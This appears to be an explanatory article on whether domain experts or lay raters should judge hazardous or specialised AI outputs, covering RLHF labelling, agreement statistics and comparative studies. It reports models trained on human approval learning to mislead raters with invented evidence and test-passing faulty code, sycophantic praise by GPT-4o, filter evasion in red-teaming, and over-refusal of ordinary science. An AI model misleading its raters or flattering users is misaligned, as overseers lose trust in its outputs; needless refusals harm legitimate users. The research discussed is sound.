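# Domain experts and lay raters as judges of hazardous or specialised AI outputs

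## What raters are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to identify outputs that are wrong, unclear or dangerous, and use those judgments to train and test the models. Almost anyone can judge a birthday poem, but a reader without training in the field may see nothing wrong with a bad answer about a drug dose, a laboratory procedure or a weakness in a computer network, so it is much less clear who should judge those outputs.

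A domain expert has professional training or long practice in the field an output is about, such as a physician or a virologist. A lay rater has no training in that field and often finds the work through a crowdsourcing platform, a website that offers small paid tasks. Many raters fall between the two, such as a medical student, a physician still in specialist training, or a pharmacist reading a question about surgery. Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. A cardiologist judging a protocol for growing viruses will know much of the vocabulary but may not know which step usually fails.

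Lay raters are seldom new to rating. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted potentially harmful outputs. It also answered their questions in a shared chat room.

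### From a label to a trained model

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man writes that he takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks what he can take for a sore knee. Answer A is friendly and detailed. It suggests ice, a few days' rest, ibuprofen with food, and a visit to the doctor if the knee still hurts in two weeks. Answer B suggests paracetamol and a call to the pharmacist in two flat sentences. Answer A would be reasonable advice for most people, but it doesn't warn that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. A lay rater who has never heard of this interaction picks the more detailed answer and marks "A is better" on the form. This record is called a label, which is one judgment by one rater on one output or pair of outputs.

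OpenAI's method for InstructGPT had three steps, and developers have used variants of it since. Contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would approve of an output. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm shifted the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

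The label is used in the second step, to train the reward model. The model gives each answer a score r and predicts that a rater will prefer A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give 50%; a lead of 2 points for A gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice, so the label "A is better" raises A's score and lowers B's. Nothing in the calculation represents the missing warning. One such label has little effect, but thousands that overlook the same omission produce a reward model that gives high scores to friendly, complete-looking answers without the warning. No person needs to read the answers in the third step.

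Two details of the procedure matter when experts are scarce. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one misjudged answer can distort eight comparisons. Labelling also continues as the model changes. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta collected labels in weekly batches because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the language model produces outputs unlike those the raters saw.

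*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for labels besides reward models: training the language model directly on human preferences, training safety classifiers (filters that separate safe content from unsafe), and building benchmarks that use human ratings as the answer key. If a rater marks the knee answer "safe", a classifier learns to let such answers through, and a benchmark counts the answer in the model's favour.

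Raters' judgments can also help assess whether a model is fit for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of actual ones and helped build tests that the company runs on new models before release. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and describes how their feedback becomes written criteria for later evaluations.

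### Four questions on one form

InstructGPT's contractors rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the output contained a hallucination (an invented fact), whether it gave harmful advice, and whether it encouraged or failed to discourage violence, terrorism or self-harm. These questions require quite different kinds of knowledge.

To judge whether an output is correct, a rater must know the field or have a trustworthy source to check against. The rater must also know what a complete answer would contain, for example to see that the knee answer is incomplete. Whether an output is understandable depends on the audience, and lay raters have direct evidence because they know whether they understood it, while a physician has to imagine not knowing the terms.

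To judge whether an output could hurt the person who follows it, a rater needs subject knowledge and some sense of who might be asking and what people do with advice. Taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, for example, can be harmless or dangerous depending on what other medicines the person takes. Whether an output would help someone hurt others depends on what that person could already do without it. Specialists use the term "uplift" for the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with other available tools. To judge uplift, a rater needs to know which information is easy to find and at which step of an attack beginners usually fail.

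An output can rate well on one criterion and badly on another. A guide to breaking into a company's network can be accurate, clear and harmless to its reader, but its accuracy and clarity make it dangerous to other people. A single "quality" score for such a guide has no fixed meaning because it depends on how much weight each rater gives each criterion. When OpenAI faced this problem with InstructGPT, it asked contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Its more recent work on sensitive conversations treats self-harm and harm to others as separate scenarios, and may later cover biology and computer security.

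Raters may not judge criteria separately, though, even when the form lists them separately. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists score chatbot responses on eight factors, including how severe any harm would be and how likely it was. Across raters, the two harm scores correlated at 0.914. The psychiatrists seem to have based both scores on one overall impression of risk.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

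When the truth about a set of outputs is known, two numbers describe a rater's performance. Sensitivity is the share of harmful or wrong outputs that the rater flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless or correct outputs that the rater flags. Suppose 10 of 100 medical answers are dangerous. A rater who flags six of those ten, and four of the ninety harmless ones, has a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of about 4%. Overall accuracy can be misleading here, because this rater is right on 92 of the 100 answers, while a rater who flags nothing is right on 90 despite missing every dangerous answer.

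The false alarm rate matters more as the danger becomes rarer. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a filter with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would find 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 9,999 other messages. Someone would then have to review all the flagged messages, of which fewer than one in a hundred would be genuine.

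### Measuring agreement

In most projects, developers hire raters because nobody knows the correct judgments of the outputs in advance. They can therefore measure only whether the raters agree with each other, and many do not publish the results. Jafari and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review, note that most major papers on training from human feedback include no agreement statistics.

Raw percentages mislead when one judgment is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 answers:

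| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater 1 passes** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each rater flags 10% of the set, and two people who flagged 10% at random would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, for an agreement of 82% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

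A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. On a widely used scale, 0.44 is "moderate". In a 2012 guide for medical researchers, McHugh considers that scale too generous and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. In the guide's real example, which is close to the invented one, people and a machine inspecting biological samples agreed 94.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.555.

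Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it can change with how often raters flag answers, even if they disagree on the same number. If the two raters above had each flagged half of the answers and still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. McHugh adds that the correction for chance assumes raters guess independently on every item, which trained raters rarely do, and recommends reporting kappa and the raw percentage agreement together.

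Other statistics estimate chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1, designed to be less sensitive to rare categories, gives 0.88 for the table above. Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle several raters, ordered scales and missing ratings, gives 0.45. One study may therefore report agreement of 0.88 and another 0.45 even though their raters are equally consistent.

Percentage agreement is even harder to interpret without the flagging rate. OpenAI reported in 2025 that clinicians who marked mental health responses as desirable or undesirable agreed 71 to 77% of the time, and it called their reliability "fair". At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if the clinicians marked half the responses undesirable, and about zero if they marked 15% undesirable.

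When raters score outputs on a scale, researchers usually report agreement as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality between the outputs. The rest comes from raters differing in strictness, applying different standards or making mistakes. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

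Among the three psychiatrists, the pooled ICC for a single rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the chatbot responses. The ICC for the average of all three was higher, at 0.525, because individual quirks partly cancel. A study that reports only the average will therefore look much more reliable than any one of its raters.

Koo and Li further caution that a low ICC can arise because the outputs were all of similar quality, which leaves little real variation to detect. They also distinguish two definitions of the ICC, one that measures whether raters give identical scores and one that allows a constant gap between them. A psychiatrist who always scores one point lower than a colleague would not change the ranking of answers, but would change which ones fall below a fixed safety threshold.

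### Why agreement does not show that raters are right

Suppose ten of the 100 answers omit a vital warning, and two lay raters miss all ten but both flag the same ten harmless answers for their curt tone. Their kappa is a perfect 1, and their sensitivity is zero. Statisticians acknowledge this limit. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a primer for physicians, covers only how closely ratings agree, not whether they are correct. McHugh quotes Cohen to the same effect, but elsewhere in the guide mistakenly interprets percent agreement as the percentage of data that is correct. When two raters give opposite yes-or-no labels, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement sets a minimum on the error, but agreement does not limit how high the error can be.

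Developers can also raise agreement without making raters more knowledgeable. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, researchers refined their instructions over several pilot rounds, and the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The better instructions may have helped annotators see the same errors, but they could in principle also have led annotators to overlook the same errors, which would raise the agreement figure just as much.

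Some teams measure how often raters agree with the researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a text summarisation project in which the researchers worked closely with their raters and reached 77% agreement with them. This is a sensible check when the researchers can judge the task themselves, as they can with a summary. Researchers without medical training can't reliably judge an answer about warfarin, so their agreement with raters wouldn't show that the ratings are correct.

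The error is hardest to notice when the same pool of people supplies both the training labels and the test scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with this kind of training, called the practice "perilous" because a good result shows that the model fits its raters, but not whether the raters captured what matters. Raters who preferred the ibuprofen answer in training will prefer similar answers in the test.

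Researchers and developers disagree about where a better standard should come from. Some think people trained in a field should label its outputs, because others cannot see the errors that matter most. Others think lay raters with good instructions judge most outputs well enough, and can do so in far larger numbers. A third group thinks experts should write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model then uses to score the outputs. OpenAI did this in its HealthBench test, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the scoring model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another.

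## The case for expert raters

The main argument for paying specialists is that adding more lay raters does not fill a gap in knowledge that they all share. Averaging the verdicts of a hundred lay raters cancels out individual carelessness, but if none of them knows that ibuprofen and warfarin interact, more labelling will not put that fact into the training data.

### Why specialised errors escape lay readers

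Omissions are the hardest errors to see, because every sentence in the answer can be true. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians and clinical psychologists to explain their choices between pairs of chatbot answers. One psychologist objected that an answer described a treatment approach without referring the reader to a professional, so a parent might think they were supposed to carry it out themselves.

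A wrong step reads much like a right one. A dose ten times too high may differ from the correct dose only in the position of a decimal point. People often judge unfamiliar advice by signs of the writer's competence, such as correct spelling, confidence and consistency. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so these signs are much less useful.

Some flaws get past trained readers too. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed pairs of experiment designs, one sound and one altered to contain a flaw, to 83 people with graduate coursework in machine learning and nine expert contractors. These reviewers picked the sound design in 123 of 210 cases, or 59%. The choice was a warm-up before the main task, so they may not have looked very hard, but their training clearly didn't make the flaws obvious.

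Readers who can't judge the substance of an answer tend to judge the way it is written, and they may misjudge that too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowdworkers rated supportive conversations, a subject in which everyone has some experience. In one dataset, crowdworkers saw a strong expression of understanding in 50% of conversations, while experts saw one in only 20%. In another, experts considered some responses dismissive, but in 48% of those conversations at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. That figure includes conversations where only one crowdworker disagreed with the experts, so a majority vote among crowdworkers might have come closer to the experts' ratings.

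### Why looking things up helps less than expected

Web search should help lay raters narrow the gap with experts, but only if they know what to look up. Nothing in the friendly ibuprofen answer suggests searching for drug interactions.

The best-known measurement comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues published in 2023 and described as "Google-proof". According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests models, experts with PhDs answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access managed 34%. The questions have four options, so the non-experts finished only nine points above guessing. (Artificial Analysis prints these figures beside the 198 hardest questions, but they come from the full set.)

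The gap between experts and non-experts is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Rein and colleagues set out to write questions that a search would not answer. Their participants also had to find an answer, whereas a rater usually judges one that a model has already written and explained, so the result may not carry over directly to rating. GPQA is now more a historical measurement of people than a test of models, since GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scores 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions. That score raises the separate problem of whether experts still know enough to correct such a model.

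Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to a rater's actual situation. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was correct for exactly three of the four questions each person received.

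Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model itself was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. The questions that the model had originally got wrong are more informative. Each participant had one, 192 in all, and 72 participants ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model happened to support the correct answer. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. By these figures, active questioning exposed the model's wrong answer in about one in five of the 192 cases.

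Lack of effort does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Recchia and colleagues told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies and found no significant effect on accuracy, although the bonus was small and nobody earned it. In a second experiment, participants checked a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

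The same researchers also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. Participants in that experiment did worse on factual questions when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. Part of the original success probably came from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. If so, they contributed knowledge they already had, which is an argument for choosing raters who know more.

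An expert's knowledge has to match the question fairly closely. In a small test for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed points on which they and a model had scored reports differently, and could keep their own judgment or switch to the model's. They switched more often when the topic was only close to their expertise than when it was within it. They may have learned something from the model's explanation, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer who hires a biologist to check a model's work on any biological topic may get a rater who mostly agrees with the model.

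### False alarms about harmless science

Lay raters can also mistake harmless outputs for dangerous ones. Words such as "virus", "toxin" and "exploit" are common in legitimate biology, pharmacology and computer security. A lay rater may well be alarmed by an explanation of how vaccine manufacturers weaken a virus and mark it harmful out of caution, while a virologist would recognise it as textbook material.

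If overcautious raters label enough ordinary science "harmful", a model trained on those labels will learn to refuse students and hospital pharmacists along with the few people who mean harm. Most questions about viruses are innocent, so wrong refusals could easily outnumber right ones. Experts can help because they know what is already in standard textbooks.

This half of the case is an inference, not a measured result. Lay raters might just as easily be too lenient with technical text they don't understand, and specialists who spend their careers thinking about attacks may also be biased towards alarm.

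### What a model learns from lay approval

When developers train a model on raters' judgments, the model can earn high scores with answers that only look correct.

Szymanski and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of expert and lay preferences. They wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians chose the better overall answer in each diet pair, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. The dietitians had 9.6 years of experience on average and the psychologists 15.2. Ten lay users per field, hired through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, later judged the same pairs. GPT-4 also judged them as an automated grader.

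| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

Across dietetics and psychology, experts agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with the experts by four points in each field, to 68% in dietetics and 64% in psychology, but lowered its agreement with lay users to 76%.

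The written explanations suggest some reasons why the experts and GPT-4 differed. Experts flagged harmful advice that GPT-4 missed. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that gave a person a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas experts often preferred a short answer that a worried client could take in.

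Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agrees more with lay users than with experts because developers tune models on lay users' preferences, but they did not test this. A proper test would train one copy of a model on expert labels and another on lay labels for the same answers, then compare the results. A simpler possible explanation, which doesn't require lay training data, is that GPT-4 and the lay users both favoured detailed answers because neither could recognise the clinical problems in them.

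The difference between experts and lay users is also less certain than the reported significance (p < 0.0001) suggests, because the researchers used only 25 questions per field. All the agreement rates with GPT-4 on overall preference are multiples of four per cent, which suggests that the researchers compared one pooled verdict per question. If so, the gap between experts and lay users is four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. Language models also do not always agree more with lay users than with experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* discusses examples in which the models judged conversations as the experts did and the crowdworkers were the outliers.

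In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to raters after a model is trained on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers knew the correct results for both tasks, so they could compare how good the model's work was with how good it looked.

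In one study, 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the model's training without knowing which were which. Training barely changed correctness, but the raters approved more outputs afterward, including many more of the wrong ones.

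| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the top row, the share of wrong answers that readers caught fell from 59% to about 35%. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote for them.

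The experiment by Wen and colleagues is evidence about what happens when a model trains against hurried, imperfect judgment. Their programmers had relevant skills but still lost sensitivity. The study did not compare experts with lay raters, so it does not show how much expertise would help.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the experiment itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reading model was given only the opening of each story during training. By their estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all, so it could reward little besides plausibility when it scored arguments about the text. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

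The reviewers then reran the public-votes setup, one of the original three. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading people. They argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in normal training, and that the reported effects are probably much too large.

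The flaw they found may still support the case for experts. A reward model without the story is roughly like a lay rater without the medical background, since both can judge whether an argument sounds good but neither can check it. Training improved the answers once the reward model had the story, though the comparison is loose because the answering model got the story back too.

Other research on human preferences offers similar evidence but does not settle who should rate. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF systematically increased models' indifference to truth. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o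 led the model to praise a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to supportive or confident answers. Chandna and colleagues point out that misleading behaviour in released products has come from training on users' feedback, which differs from hired raters' judgments.

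These results show that people's approval is a flawed target for training, but not that expert approval would be a much better one, because none of the researchers trained a model on each kind of label and compared the two. Experts can also be swayed by flattery or miss a warning when hurried. The case for expert raters requires only that specialists would approve fewer of the errors that matter, and that training would then reward those errors less.

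### How OpenAI justifies recruiting specialists

Developers make a related argument when they choose people for red teaming, or probing a model for harmful or faulty behaviour. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give four reasons for bringing in outsiders: they may discover new risks, find ways around existing safeguards, supply knowledge of a field, and give an assessment that others can trust because it is independent of the company.

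Only the point about knowledge of a field strictly requires a specialist. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, which any listener could have noticed. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its filters by describing harmless things that look like the forbidden content, which takes ingenuity but not specialist training. For OpenAI's o1 models, by contrast, scientists assessed how well the models developed protocols for biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. A tester who had never worked in a laboratory could not have judged whether such a protocol would work.

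In the natural sciences and computer security, OpenAI asks testers where a model's abilities meaningfully change the risk, for example by making a task faster or cheaper or by reducing the expertise it requires. This is essentially a question about uplift, and testers need specialist knowledge to answer it because they must know how long the task takes now and what it costs. Testers also record a risk level, often with their reasons, which gives OpenAI more information than a preference between two answers would.

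Ahmad and colleagues give examples that illustrate the argument for specialists, but they do not measure the benefit because they do not compare specialists with lay testers. OpenAI, not the specialists, decides whether a finding violates its policies or requires a new one, and its view of acceptable behaviour may differ from the testers'.

They also argue, in a list of red teaming's limitations, that as models reason better about sophisticated subjects, people will need more knowledge to judge correctly how risky an output is. A graduate student who could spot the errors in one model's protocols may miss dangerous errors in its successor's. On this reasoning, a developer has to hire raters with more expertise as its models improve.

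## The case for lay raters

Much of what people ask a chatbot can be judged without a specialist. Supporters of lay rating can therefore doubt that gaps in raters' knowledge matter for most outputs, even if they accept that nobody spots a drug interaction they have never heard of. Developers may be able to make up for those gaps with more raters or better reference material. Lay raters may also be the better judges of some questions, such as whether an explanation is clear or a remark is insulting.

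### Several cheap labels in place of one expert label

A single lay rater makes careless mistakes, but different raters tend to make them on different items, so a vote or an average cancels out many of them. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested how well this works on five language tasks that already had expert labels, collecting ten lay labels for every item through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, credit the results with driving the widespread use of crowdsourced labels in language research.

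The most detailed comparison used 100 news headlines. Raters scored each headline for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall, and the researchers measured how well the scores correlated with those of a panel of experts. One lay rater did worse than one expert on all seven scales, but the average of four lay raters was about as good as an expert overall. Two lay raters were enough to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine. For fear, even ten lay raters fell slightly short of one expert (a correlation of 0.689 against 0.711).

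The other four tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Ten lay raters combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Score how similar two words are | Correlation of 0.952 with published scores | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agree on 91 to 96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
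| Choose the right meaning of "president" | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

In the last task, the lay raters' vote differed from the expert label on only one of 177 examples, and the expert label was wrong. It marked "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company, and nine of the ten lay raters disagreed. All 21,690 labels in the five tasks cost $25.82.

Lay labels also worked as training data. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the emotion scores of new headlines. On five of the seven scales, the program predicted better when trained on one set of lay labels than on one expert's labels. The researchers suggest that each expert has a personal bias, which the program learns, while a set of lay labels mixes the biases of several people. If so, a developer who can afford only one expert may do better with a varied group of lay raters, at least on tasks like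 this.

A developer can improve the vote further by checking each worker's answers against a small number of expert labels. In the simplest version, the vote of a worker who is right with probability a has weight log(a/(1 − a)). This weight is about 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who is guessing, so one worker at 90% can outvote five at 60%. A fuller version of the method raised accuracy by 4.0% on the sentence task and 3.4% on the event-ordering task.

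These results support lay rating only for tasks like the ones in the experiment. Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought would be natural and learnable for non-experts, and nearly everyone who reads English knows what a president is. Their weighting formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another, given the true answer. This assumption is reasonable for careless mistakes but poor for mistakes about facts that none of the workers know.

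### When lay raters miss the same harms

The share of harmful answers that a group of lay raters catches depends heavily on whether they miss harms independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five raters catches 30% of harmful answers, and a developer treats an answer as harmful if any rater flags it. If the raters miss harms independently, the chance that all five miss a harmful answer is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they catch about 83%.

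Now suppose that no lay rater can detect half of the harms, and that each rater catches 60% of the other half. Each rater still catches 30% overall. But five raters together now catch 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or just under 50%, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 50%.

More raters also raise more false alarms. If each rater independently flags 5% of harmless answers by mistake, at least one of five raters will flag about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵).

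| Number of raters | Harms caught, independent misses | Harms caught, half invisible to all | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% | 64% |

A majority vote avoids most of the false alarms. If an answer counts as harmful only when at least three of the five raters flag it, only about 0.1% of harmless answers are wrongly flagged. But if the raters' misses are independent, the vote would catch just 16% of the harms, fewer than one rater would alone, because a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

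*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real data. University students learned to tell cancerous white blood cells from healthy ones, then classified hundreds of images. In the group where 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes of three, five and seven students missed even more. People tend to answer "no" more often when the thing they are looking for is rare, which pushes all the raters towards the same mistake.

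Specialist training doesn't reliably protect against this bias, which earlier researchers also found in radiology and airport baggage screening. But the bias may be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. In a later experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform, where 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by giving raters practice images, half of them cancerous, and by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Some of the researchers work for a labelling company, so they have an interest in showing that crowds can do the job. Their fixes also depend on raters being able to see the difference between the cells, and more practice images wouldn't help raters who don't know that an answer about warfarin is missing a warning.

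Crowdworkers who check facts make both careless errors and shared ones. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowdworkers' verdicts on public statements with those of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Many of the errors came from workers who answered at random, which a developer can reduce by screening workers or adding more of them. Other errors depended on the statement. The statements that workers judged worst included one that required close attention to medical terms and one that required legal knowledge. Crowdworkers can also share errors because their standards differ from those of experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and averaging ratings from more crowdworkers would not remove that difference.

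Chatbots have added another source of shared error since 2008. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen answers written by a language model. The survey did not cover multiple-choice labels, so it doesn't show how often raters use chatbots to choose them. But if five raters ask the same chatbot whether an answer is safe, the developer gets little more than one independent opinion.

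Language models have also weakened the argument from cost. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowdworkers agreed with human coders less than language models did when classifying the same texts. The crowdworkers judged only 20 texts, which the researchers had chosen for unusually high or low agreement among the models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other work. Still, a developer who only wants cheap labels for an easy task can now use a language model, which wasn't an option when Snow and colleagues ran their experiment.

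### A written reference in place of training

A lay rater may not need years of medical training to judge an answer if someone supplies the relevant facts. Checking an answer against those facts is much easier than searching the web, because the rater knows where to look and can trust the source.

Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of the idea in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*. Patients preparing for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, must follow detailed instructions about food, medicines and a laxative drink. The researchers had language models play both the patient and an "AI Coach" that answered the patient's questions. An attending physician, a doctor in specialist training, a medical student and a layperson then judged whether the coach's answers were correct according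 to a hospital's written instructions. All four followed detailed rating guidelines that the team had refined after a pilot.

On the 50 conversations that all four raters judged, agreement among the three medical raters was 0.74 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed to cope with rare categories. Including the layperson lowered it to 0.68 and lowered raw agreement from 82% to 79%. If these percentages are averages over pairs of raters, the layperson agreed with the medical raters about 76% of the time. Kaumenova and colleagues found only one factual error by the layperson, who thought patients could eat gummy bears the day before the procedure.

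This is a good result for lay rating, but it comes from a single lay rater, who was also the study's first author. Unlike the other raters, she knew which model had written each answer, and she presumably knew the instructions and the guidelines far better than a newly hired crowdworker would. A stronger test would give the same instructions to several dozen people with no part in the research.

The layperson differed from the medical raters mainly in following the instructions more closely. DeepSeek-R1, the language model the researchers chose as an automated grader, also followed them more closely. In one case, the coach wrongly described Tylenol as belonging to the same class of drugs as ibuprofen. DeepSeek-R1 marked the answer wrong, but the experts considered the mistake harmless because the real danger came from blood thinners such as warfarin. Instructions can help a reader spot a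 wrong answer but may not help them judge how much the error matters. The guidelines defined harmful errors, such as those that could lead to a cancelled procedure, but the agreement figures cover only correctness.

The approach also needs a document that covers the question. Of 120 patient questions the researchers sorted by difficulty, 46 had no answer in the instructions. The rater's task was still manageable because the coach was supposed to refer those patients to their doctor or nurse. A general chatbot answers questions on thousands of subjects, and someone with the right knowledge would have to choose or write a reference for each one.

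If a written reference were all that a judge needed, a language model with the same instructions should do well too. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of four models that the researchers tried as graders, and its F1 score was only 0.57. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.56 × 0.58 / (0.56 + 0.58) = 0.57

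The grader missed 42% of the wrong answers, and 44% of its flags were on answers that the experts had accepted. Some of those flags were reasonable, because they marked departures from the instructions that the experts had let pass.

The researchers then used DeepSeek-R1 as a safety filter that replaced every answer it judged wrong with advice to contact a healthcare provider. For Mistral Large, the weakest model, the number of harmful answers fell from 33 to 11. For the two strongest models tested with the filter, it removed one harmful error each, leaving eight for GPT-4.1 and nine for o3. The most common harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to mention that the patient needs someone to drive them. The filter was least useful on the models a hospital would be most likely to choose, though these are 2025 models and newer graders may well do better.

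### Lay people as the authority on their own reactions

Lay raters are the best source on whether they understood an answer, trust it or find it offensive. Their reactions are part of what the developer wants to measure, and an expert's label would only be a guess about how other people react.

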